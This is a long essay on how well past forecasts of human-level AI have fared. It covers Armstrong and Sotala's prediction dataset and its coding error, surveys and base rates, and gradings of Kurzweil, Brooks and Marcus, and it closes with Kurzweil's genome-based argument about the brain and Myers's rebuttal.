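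### Ninety-five predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample of past predictions, because people remember them for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

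Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source was a survey or another collection of expert opinions, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecaster dated only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

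For phrases such as "during this century", he decided from context what the writer meant. This method makes different kinds of statements comparable, but it treats some dates as medians that their authors may have intended as most likely years or outer limits.

Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. Excluding the few dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Most of these forecasters must therefore be wrong by decades, whenever HLMI arrives. About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters choose dates about twenty years away because these make their work seem relevant but come too late to embarrass them during their careers.

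It is not always a mistake to keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, will always put the median 20 years ahead. But the pattern does suggest that decades of research did little to shorten forecasters' expected wait. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reports weak evidence of a preference for about 20 years, but little evidence that a bias causes it.

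Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that they could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', and they concluded that experts seemed to add nothing. They compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by others. Of the expert predictions, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the others, and charts of the two groups looked nearly identical. A chart of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked similar, although 15 cases are too few to prove much.

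### The spreadsheet error

Four years later Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that one column recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and that "expert authority", one of eight possible entries, appeared for 62 predictions. The entry seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whoever made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as meaning that the forecaster was an expert, and both agreed that the finding was based on an error.

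An expert who gave reasons was therefore grouped with the non-experts, and a journalist who relied on experts could be grouped with the experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and two others were in both groups because they made several predictions and explained only some of them. Since the groups were mixed in this way, it's not surprising that they looked alike.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. His new comparison used a slightly wider range, from 10 to 25 years:

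| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But the groups clearly differ, and the people who work on AGI expect it soonest. They may know more than the others, but people who already expect AGI soon may also be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts guesses that groups selected for optimism in this way give median dates about two decades earlier. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, because we won't know whose dates were closest until HLMI arrives.

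The error did not affect the wide spread of dates or the clustering in the whole set, since neither depends on who counts as an expert. It did remove the support for the claim that experts do no better than others, though nobody has shown that the claim is false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the claim by then.

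### The Maes–Garreau law

According to the "Maes–Garreau law", people predict that a technology will arrive just within their own lifetime. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed it in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Applied to AI, the law suggests that forecasters are engaged in wishful thinking, since a sufficiently capable AI might save them from dying.

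Armstrong and Sotala tested the law by comparing the predicted year of AI with the forecaster's expected year of death, which they could estimate for 55 predictions. The two years were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55, or 22%. If forecasters had ignored their own deaths and the predicted years had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would have been that close. The difference could easily be due to chance.

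A looser version of the law, that people predict AI will arrive before they die, is harder to test, because a 35-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits it without any wishful thinking. A better test would be whether older forecasters predict shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts also concludes that the law probably has little effect on forecasts of human-level AI, so pointing out a forecaster's age does not show a flaw in the forecast.

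### Tools for judging a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala sort predictions into four types, because each needs different evidence. A timeline prediction gives a date for a milestone. A scenario describes what would follow if something happened, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. A plan is a claim that a certain method, such as scanning a brain and simulating the scan, would work if someone carried it out. A plan can be sound even if nobody funds it, so a passed date does not refute it. The last type covers obstacles and general claims about the field, including claims that AI is impossible.

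It is useful to restate sceptics' claims as something that could be observed. One of Armstrong and Sotala's examples is a mathematical argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. A machine could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet, so the argument places almost no limit on what machines will do, even though it seems to rule out AI.

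Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychologists' findthat experts judge well when the task repeats, when it can be broken into parts, when objective analysis is possible and, above all, when they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but people who forecast HLMI may never find out during their careers. AI timelines clearly meet only one of the ten conditions on Armstrong and Sotala's list, which is that everybody expects some errors. Forecasters can improve these conditions by breaking the problem into parts, building an explicit model and making short-term predictions that others can check, as Kurzweil has done.

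Two early cases show the limits of such criteria. In 1955 four scientists, including Minsky, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College where ten people would study how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one such problem in a summer. They had built computers and programs and learned from experience what worked, and their plan divided the problem sensibly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no such experience when he attacked the field in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth group should have been far more reliable than Dreyfus by every reasonable measure, yet he was right that the optimism would fade and that the programs of the time would fail to handle ambiguous language. The Dartmouth group's experience came from tasks such as calculation, which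 is hard for people but easy for computers. They had no feedback on ordinary language, where the reverse was true.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress through steady work and money, and outsiders can often predict it fairly well. Moore's Law is the best example, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a regular trend. Insight is progress that needs an idea nobody has had yet. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and they at least know what they are trying to prove. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and gave a range of five to 500 years.

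Many forecasters expect AI when computers reach some level of power, and so assume that only grind remains. Armstrong and Sotala object that forecasters seldom argue for this assumption. Even where grind is enough, the date can be badly wrong if the forecaster doesn't know how much the goal requires. Deep Blue's hardware, for example, was many doublings more powerful than what Simon had in 1957.

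Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a forecast based on a historical pattern by asking whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, predicts the date of the next economic revolution from the intervals between earlier ones, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If Europe had lacked coal, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the intervals would have changed. Hanson must therefore assume either that the timing did not depend on such accidents or that the pattern was partly luck. Moore's Law does better on this test because it seems to need only a market economy and no major catastrophe.

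### What most researchers expected in 1972

Not everyone in the field agreed with the early researchers whom critics quote. In 1972 a poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, how long it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Michie (1973) published the answers as a chart in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, and warned that such forecasts did not yet have an objective basis. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

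The 20-year answers failed in 1992 and the 50-year answers in 2022. The 42% who expected a longer wait have not yet been proved wrong. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than those in almost all later surveys up to that time. She counted 63 answers to the question, but only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the database that Armstrong and Sotala used. Armstrong's procedure counts a whole survey as one prediction, so the 63 scientists' answers together had no more influence on the result than one journalist's prediction.

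According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie's article gives little detail about the poll's method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Respondents apparently had only a few time spans to choose from, and no one asked how confident they were. Even so, the poll contradicts the popular story that AI researchers have always said human-level AI is twenty years away. Muehlhauser's reading of the field's history agrees with the poll. He thinks the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems.

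### What follows from a record of failure

Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI had a recurring pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Critics now make a similar argument with sixty more years of evidence. They say that people since the 1950s have predicted human-level AI within a few decades, and that every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. They conclude that today's predictions are probably wrong too, because they look much the same.

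All 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data failed for the same reason, which is that HLMI had not arrived by 2012. They would have failed however well the forecasters had reasoned. Because the failures were not independent, counting them separately makes the argument seem stronger than it is.

The published predictions are also a skewed sample of what researchers believed. People are more likely to publish a prediction if its date is striking, and journalists are more likely to print it. AI Impacts guesses that this makes public statements more optimistic than survey answers, but by less than a decade. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members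 of such groups may have made the same errors as one another, as today's forecasters may.

Lists of failed predictions also tend to omit those made by sceptics. The 17 earliest predictions that The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks as falsified are all predictions that something would happen. But sceptics have been wrong too. In the summer of 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Todd found that most forecasters also underestimated more recent AI progress. Sceptics' errors are harder to identify because sceptics less often name a date, and someone who says "never" can be proved wrong only if the event happens.

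Another problem with the inductive argument is that people predict almost every technology too early before it arrives. Simon, Minsky and Good would have been wrong whether HLMI arrives in 2030 or 2100. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival, is therefore close to 1, and the old failures do almost nothing to favour 2100 over 2030. They do rule out the years that have passed, and they are a reason to distrust anyone who uses the same methods. The failures of the 1960s count against a forecaster who relies on a hunch, or who takes success at one hard task as proof of general ability. A forecaster who extends a measured trend is using a different method and has to defend that one instead.

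Researchers who study technology forecasts have an easier task, because they can grade many separate events. Richard Albright reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as likely by 2000. Carie Mullins graded a large collection of forecasts about many technologies, and Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. All of them had both hits and misses to compare, so they could ask which kinds of forecast do better. But their hit rates can't simply be applied to HLMI, because most of the forecasts they graded concerned a particular device or capability, and a machine that can do all human work is a much more ambitious target.

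The number of years without HLMI can still provide a starting probability. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has not happened in *n* years has a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, researchers had been trying for 70 years by late 2026. The rule therefore gives HLMI a 1 in 72 chance, or 1.4%, of arriving in the next year, and about a 12% chance within ten years.

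Counting by years treats 1960, when a few laboratories worked on AI, as equal to 2026. If we count units of research effort instead, and the next ten years bring as much effort as the previous seventy combined, the same rule gives about a 50% chance of human-level AI arriving in that decade. Both calculations use the same record of failure, so a critic who cites that record to argue for a low probability is also assuming that a year of AI research now contributes no more than a year did then.

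## Grading the forecaster, optimist or sceptic

Some forecasters may deserve more trust than AI forecasters as a group. We can find out by grading their past predictions, but the result depends heavily on the grader. Estimates of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7% to 86%, and the highest is his own.

### A procedure for both sides

The grader first collects every dated prediction in a fixed set of sources, such as one book, because picking examples can make almost any record look good or bad. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) grades his own predictions for 2009 and complains, with some reason, about a commentator who listed three accurate and five false predictions out of 147.

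The grader then decides what will count as true before looking up what happened. When Stuart Armstrong organised a grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, he told volunteers beforehand to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19, in instructions quoted in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Without that rule, they might have marked Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings would be remote as true, although it was false in 2019 and became true in 2020 only because of the pandemic.

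Several people with no stake in the result should judge the forecasts, since honest graders often disagree. The last step is to compare the forecaster with a simple baseline, a rule that takes no insight, such as giving every event a 50% chance or saying "not yet" to every new technology. A forecaster who can't beat such a rule has shown no skill, however many of their predictions were correct.

### The Brier score

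If the forecaster gave probabilities, the grader can calculate a Brier score. For *N* forecasts, with *p* for each stated probability and *o* for each outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the formula is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and someone who gives everything a 50% chance scores 0.25.

Here are two invented forecasters who answered the same four questions about the coming year:

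| Event | Happened? | Bold forecaster | Squared gap | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis open in a new city | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.0900 |
| A new model leads a coding test | Yes | 90% | 0.0100 | 65% | 0.1225 |
| A home robot sells for under $5,000 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.0900 |
| A laboratory releases its next model by June | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 60% | 0.3600 |
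| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.23** | | **0.17** |

Both were on the right side of 50% three times out of four, so they have the same hit rate. But the cautious forecaster has the better score, and the bold one barely beats someone who says 50% every time. If the laboratory had released its model on time, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.004 and the cautious one 0.12. One surprise can reverse the ranking, so a grader needs many more than four forecasts.

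Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an average squared gap of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

Kurzweil and most other well-known AI forecasters make flat statements without probabilities, so graders usually have to count hits.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In his 2010 essay, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum reported an earlier count, in which he found 108 predictions in the book and marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

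Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers received the statements in random order and worked down the list, rating each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer rated all 172 and the others rated at least ten each, for a total of 531 assessments. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. A separate group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, graded more harshly, but Armstrong and colleagues trust its results less because its grading was neither blinded nor randomised. *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's 2013 post, gives the totals for both groups.

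Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of 3,078 assessments by 34 volunteers. They rated 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers completed the whole list.

| Grading | Statements | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
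| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". "In between" means partially correct in Kurzweil's grading and impossible to decide in the other gradings.

Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marks this correct, and his evidence includes music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He is counting devices attached to clothing or carried in pockets as embedded, a standard that pocket calculators already met in 1980.

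Kurzweil had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he calls this essentially correct. He gets close to a dozen by imagining someone at a desk and counting the printer, and he adds that a processor with several cores will soon count as several computers. A grader who pictures an ordinary person with a phone and a laptop would call the prediction false.

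Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he wrote the essay, IBM was building such a machine and expected it to start work in 2012. Nobody disputes these facts, only whether a ten-year forecast that comes true three years late is right. Kurzweil counts it as essentially correct.

A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer reports marking the first half false and the second half true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a sentence whose only bold claim had failed.

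In his defence, Kurzweil says that he specified his predictions by decade, not by year, and that his critics claimed he was off by decades or centuries, or that the events would never happen. He gives the example of his bet with Kapor. If a machine first passes the Turing test in 2033, four years after the deadline, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil thinks his view of the future will have been essentially correct.

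That is a fair answer to someone who says that machines will never pass the test. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know how far to trust his dates, since that reader needs to know about a four-year error. Lateness also doesn't explain most of the gap for 2009, because Armstrong's volunteers had already allowed two extra years and still judged fewer than half of the statements true.

### Comparing Kurzweil with a baseline

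Armstrong's volunteers judged about 48% of Kurzweil's statements for 2009 true and about 26% of those for 2019, excluding undecided ratings. If we read his statements as certain predictions, his Brier scores would be 0.52 and 0.74. Someone who denied every statement with equal certainty would have had lower, and therefore better, scores of 0.48 and 0.26.

That comparison is harsh, because someone who denies every prediction is using a list that Kurzweil had to think of. A specific prediction can be impressive even if it has less than an even chance of coming true. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive given how specific many of the predictions were, though they admit this judgement is subjective. Measuring the difficulty properly would have required asking other people in 1999 how likely they thought each prediction was.

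The totals also count Kurzweil's related predictions as if they were independent. The 34 volunteers' ratings were unanimous on five of the statements for 2019, and all five were rated "false". These all concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, so he lost several points for one mistaken expectation. He could likewise gain several points from one correct expectation about computer chips.

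Armstrong and colleagues conclude that readers should pay more attention to Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing than to his personal judgement, since his self-grading suggests he makes poor use of feedback. The engineer Dan Luu, who published his own grading of futurists in 2022, thinks the model is part of the problem, because Kurzweil rounds the evidence up to fit it. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, 15 years after the prediction, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

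A reader can still use Kurzweil's forecasts by correcting for his record. His unhedged predictions have had roughly a 50% chance of being right when they looked ten years ahead, and roughly 25% when they looked twenty years ahead.

### Brooks and "no earlier than"

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his notation, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050. After eight years, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

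A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner. If Brooks says that robots will not give elderly people general physical help before 2028, he is right whether such robots arrive in 2028, in 2070 or never. Someone who expected them in 2029 and someone who thought them impossible could both have made this prediction, and would get the same score. A sceptic can therefore accumulate many correct predictions by choosing early dates for difficult tasks.

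This explains how Brooks can be right and still call himself too optimistic. In 2018 he expected the robots much sooner than he does now, because he hoped governments would see the coming shortage of carers and pay for the research. Brooks (2026), in a second review that summer titled *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, calls his dates for people on Mars, no earlier than 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic". He still expects to mark them as "not wrong".

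A prediction with both an earliest and a latest date is a much better test, because it can fail in either direction. Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. He says that large language models fit, because they became the accepted next big thing in 2023 and the key paper dates from 2017, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But he explains in the same review that language models are built from neural networks with many layers, which is what deep learning means. A strict grader could therefore say that they are more deep learning rather than something beyond it.

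In his summer review, Brooks also graded seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 before those dates had passed. In all six that he counts as successes, he had said that something would happen "no earlier than" a given date. In the seventh, he predicted regular tourist flights to the edge of space, more often than weekly, by 2026. That prediction failed after both companies in the business paused their flights. Brooks first lists it among the predictions that have proved correct, then says a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic.

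Some of these early verdicts are safe. Brooks had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028, but his early verdict on that prediction rests on a new forecast. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks can't see it expanding fivefold in 2027. He is probably right, but a grader should leave the entry blank until 2028. To his credit, he made this prediction easier to refute by agreeing to count taxis that get help from remote staff.

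Brooks is less generous to Waymo elsewhere. Since 2025 he has used the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but are not what companies had promised. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks replies that people in 2018 were promising cars that drove themselves, whereas Waymo employs remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left, and pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. This help can matter a great deal, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that stationary Waymos blocked intersections.

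Brooks's reading is reasonable, since "driverless" can mean that nobody intervenes from anywhere. But a passenger in a car with an empty driver's seat could also reasonably call it driverless, and the wording of Brooks's prediction doesn't settle which meaning applies. Brooks narrows a definition so that an event has not yet happened, much as Kurzweil stretches one after the event so that a prediction has come true. An independent grader with written criteria would fix both problems.

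His similar argument about flying cars is stronger. He predicted that Americans would not be able to buy one before 2036, and a company has since sold a few single-seat electric aircraft to rich customers. These aircraft have no wheels and can't move along the ground, so it is hard to call them cars.

Brooks has made five new predictions for the ten years to 2036, and most will be harder to grade than his earlier ones. One is that robots' dexterity in ordinary use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands. Unless he specifies how many objects a robot must handle, and how fast, only he will be able to decide whether he was right.

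### Marcus and Dreyfus

Gary Marcus's ten-task bet with Miles Brundage is easier to grade than a statement that AI is overhyped because it has a threshold and a deadline. Marcus loses if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. A few of the tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, still depend on taste. Both the bet and his forecast that AGI will not arrive this decade are still open, and he shouldn't get credit for the forecast each time a year passes without AGI.

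Marcus's dismissals of other people's forecasts are harder to score. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast that AI would soon rival top mathematicians, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". That phrase gives no probability, but it would be an odd way to describe something with a one in three chance. His dismissal looks much more doubtful now that OpenAI has published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many of them include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

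These papers don't show that Schmidt was right, because a grader would still have to decide what it means to rival a top mathematician and whether AI did so by Schmidt's deadline. If AI did so only later, he deserves at most the partial credit Simon earned for chess. But Marcus called the forecast a fantasy, which is a stronger claim than saying it was a year or two early.

Hubert Dreyfus had a similar weakness. In 1965, alongside correct warnings, he wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers and that nobody could yet work directly towards building intelligent machines. He did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. He later said he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues grade what he wrote in 1965 and ignore the later explanation. A grader should also judge Kurzweil, Brooks and Marcus by what they wrote at the time, not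 by how they explained it later.

### Whether a short-range record carries over

None of these forecasters has a long series of graded predictions about dates thirty or more years ahead. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, looked for such a record among science-fiction writers. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. The research group Arb, working for Karnofsky, found 475 files containing about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It scored each prediction for accuracy, and for difficulty on a five-point scale. Nearly all the predictions were about dates at least 30 years ahead.

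Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including some that Karnofsky finds far from obvious. Clarke did about as well on easier predictions, and Heinlein got about 35% right, with few impressive successes. Karnofsky calls this record "fine". He expects today's AI forecasters to do better because they weigh evidence and counter-arguments, whereas the three writers were mostly guessing. He thinks even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would make their forecasts worth taking seriously.

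Luu reaches the opposite conclusion. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that all of them had poor records. He rated Kurzweil 7% accurate, using Wikipedia's list of his predictions, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they seldom studied their mistakes. The people who did better, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, knew their subjects deeply. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luu also thinks this record counts against current attempts to predict the distant future.

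The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Luu and Karnofsky graded different people on predictions of different difficulty, so their percentages aren't comparable. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly bets against bad predictions and makes very conservative ones of his own, so we can't infer much from his score about how he would do on a hard question. Luu also chose his successful forecasters from memory, which he admits may bias the comparison. He applies a looser standard to the old leadership of Microsoft than he would likely apply to a futurist, praising their "uncanny accuracy" although their dates were too vague to score.

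Luu's explanation of why some forecasters fail is more useful than his percentages. It suggests that a good short-range record is the best guide to longer forecasts when the forecaster uses the same knowledge and methods for both. Brooks has spent fifty years in AI and robotics, which should help him judge how quickly a robot can move from a laboratory to people's homes. That experience is less help in judging how soon AI will be able to do research, which depends on software that can spread without factories or repair crews. A forecaster who has done well at predicting next year's benchmark scores has more relevant experience for the research question, but less for the one about robots.

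The direction of a forecaster's past errors may carry over to new forecasts better than the hit rate does. *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression, based on many old predictions and histories of technology, that futurists judge well what will become possible but often expect it too soon. "Elite common sense", by contrast, nearly always underestimates what will become possible. Kurzweil fits the description of futurists, and even Brooks thinks that most of his own errors were optimistic. This is a reason to move a futurist's date later, but not to say that the event won't happen.

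A forecaster's record should also count for less as direct evidence accumulates. In 2020, someone who knew only how Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions had turned out might have given his 2029 Turing test forecast a 25% chance, or less because it was made further in advance. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters made him the clear favourite to win his bet on the test. They could still be wrong, but they had seen what chatbots could do, which was much better evidence about the bet than how his old predictions about jewellery and virtual reality had turned out.

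## The argument that the genome shows the brain can soon be reverse-engineered

Kurzweil's record gives his forecasts a starting probability, and a good argument for a particular date could raise it. At the Singularity Summit in August 2010, he argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the human genome, which gives rise to the brain, holds little information by computing standards.

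### From base pairs to lines of code

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, so two bits are enough to record it. Ganapati reported the rest of Kurzweil's calculation:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each | 6 billion bits |
| Divide by 8 to get bytes | 750 million bytes (Kurzweil says about 800 million) |
| Compress by removing repetition | 50 million bytes |
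| Take half of that for the brain | 25 million bytes |
| Convert to program code, at 25 bytes a line | 1 million lines |

Terry Sejnowski, who headed a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain.

The compression step is the weakest. Kurzweil calls it lossless, meaning that the whole genome could be recovered from the compressed version. But programs written to compress DNA typically shrink it by only about a fifth, to some 600 million bytes, because copies of a repeated sequence have come to differ over time. His 50 million is more plausible as an estimate of the functional DNA. Comparisons between mammals suggest that evolution has preserved roughly a tenth of the genome, or 75 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure has also varied. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer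 scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, "less than Microsoft Word". His *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gave a range of 30 to 100 million.

The last two steps are also rough. Nobody can isolate the brain's half of the genome, because most traits have what *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) calls a "complex, distributed genetic architecture". Kurzweil also compares compressed DNA with uncompressed program code. Code shrinks to about a quarter of its size when compressed, so his 25 million bytes correspond to perhaps four million lines.

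These corrections hardly matter for Kurzweil's purpose. In his reply to Myers, he said he was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Even the entire uncompressed genome comes to only 30 million lines. He called the calculation one of several arguments for a simple design and "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He expected researchers to learn how the brain works by studying brains. The press report left out this context, so a reader could easily mistake the arithmetic for a method. But in Edge he had already described scanning the brain and modelling whole clusters of neurons with equivalent algorithms, which supports his account.

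### The date he gave

Kurzweil said the 2020 date in the press report was not his. He said he had expected people to understand the brain's basic principles of operation "within two decades, not one decade, as Myers reports".

Other evidence supports Kurzweil's correction. *How to Build a Brain Wrong* (Rennie, 2010) quoted the *Wired* article on 17 August with the wording "just two decades away", so the magazine had apparently changed its text while a syndicated copy kept the old one. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil had predicted affordable hardware powerful enough to emulate the brain by 2020 and the software around 2030, and a listener could easily confuse the two dates. When O'Keefe asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029" (*Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, 2013). Counting 2020 among his failed predictions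 therefore means judging him on a misreport.

It is less clear what Kurzweil expected by 2030. Understanding the brain's basic principles is much easier than building a working brain. Novella pointed out on Skepticblog that a phrase such as "basic functions" is so vague that Kurzweil could claim success at any point, and that scientists had arguably already met that standard in 2010.

### What Myers objected to

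Myers called it "utterly false" that the design of the brain is in the genome. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and the conditional rules for using them. He described the genome as data and the organism's growth as the program, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. What a gene does in one cell depends on the history of a few hundred billion others. Development therefore adds information that the DNA sequence lacks, and nobody knew how to calculate the result from the sequence.

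Myers illustrated this with RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. It switches on a complex of other proteins that affects how cells grow and multiply. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence. Myers mocked Kurzweil for supposedly reducing RHEB to 12 bytes. He seems to have counted one byte for each amino acid and then divided by 16, the ratio of 800 million to 50 million. That ratio doesn't apply to a single gene, which would shrink far less, because most of the compression Kurzweil described comes from sequences repeated many times across the genome. At two bits per base pair, the code for RHEB takes 138 bytes. Myers's example still works with the corrected figure, because nobody can tell what RHEB does from those 138 bytes.

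Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from an unknown protein sequence. He had also complained that scientists could not yet work out from a protein's sequence how it folds, which he called an essential first step. Late in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. This largely removed one of the obstacles on his list within ten years, although scientists can infer only part of what a protein does from its shape.

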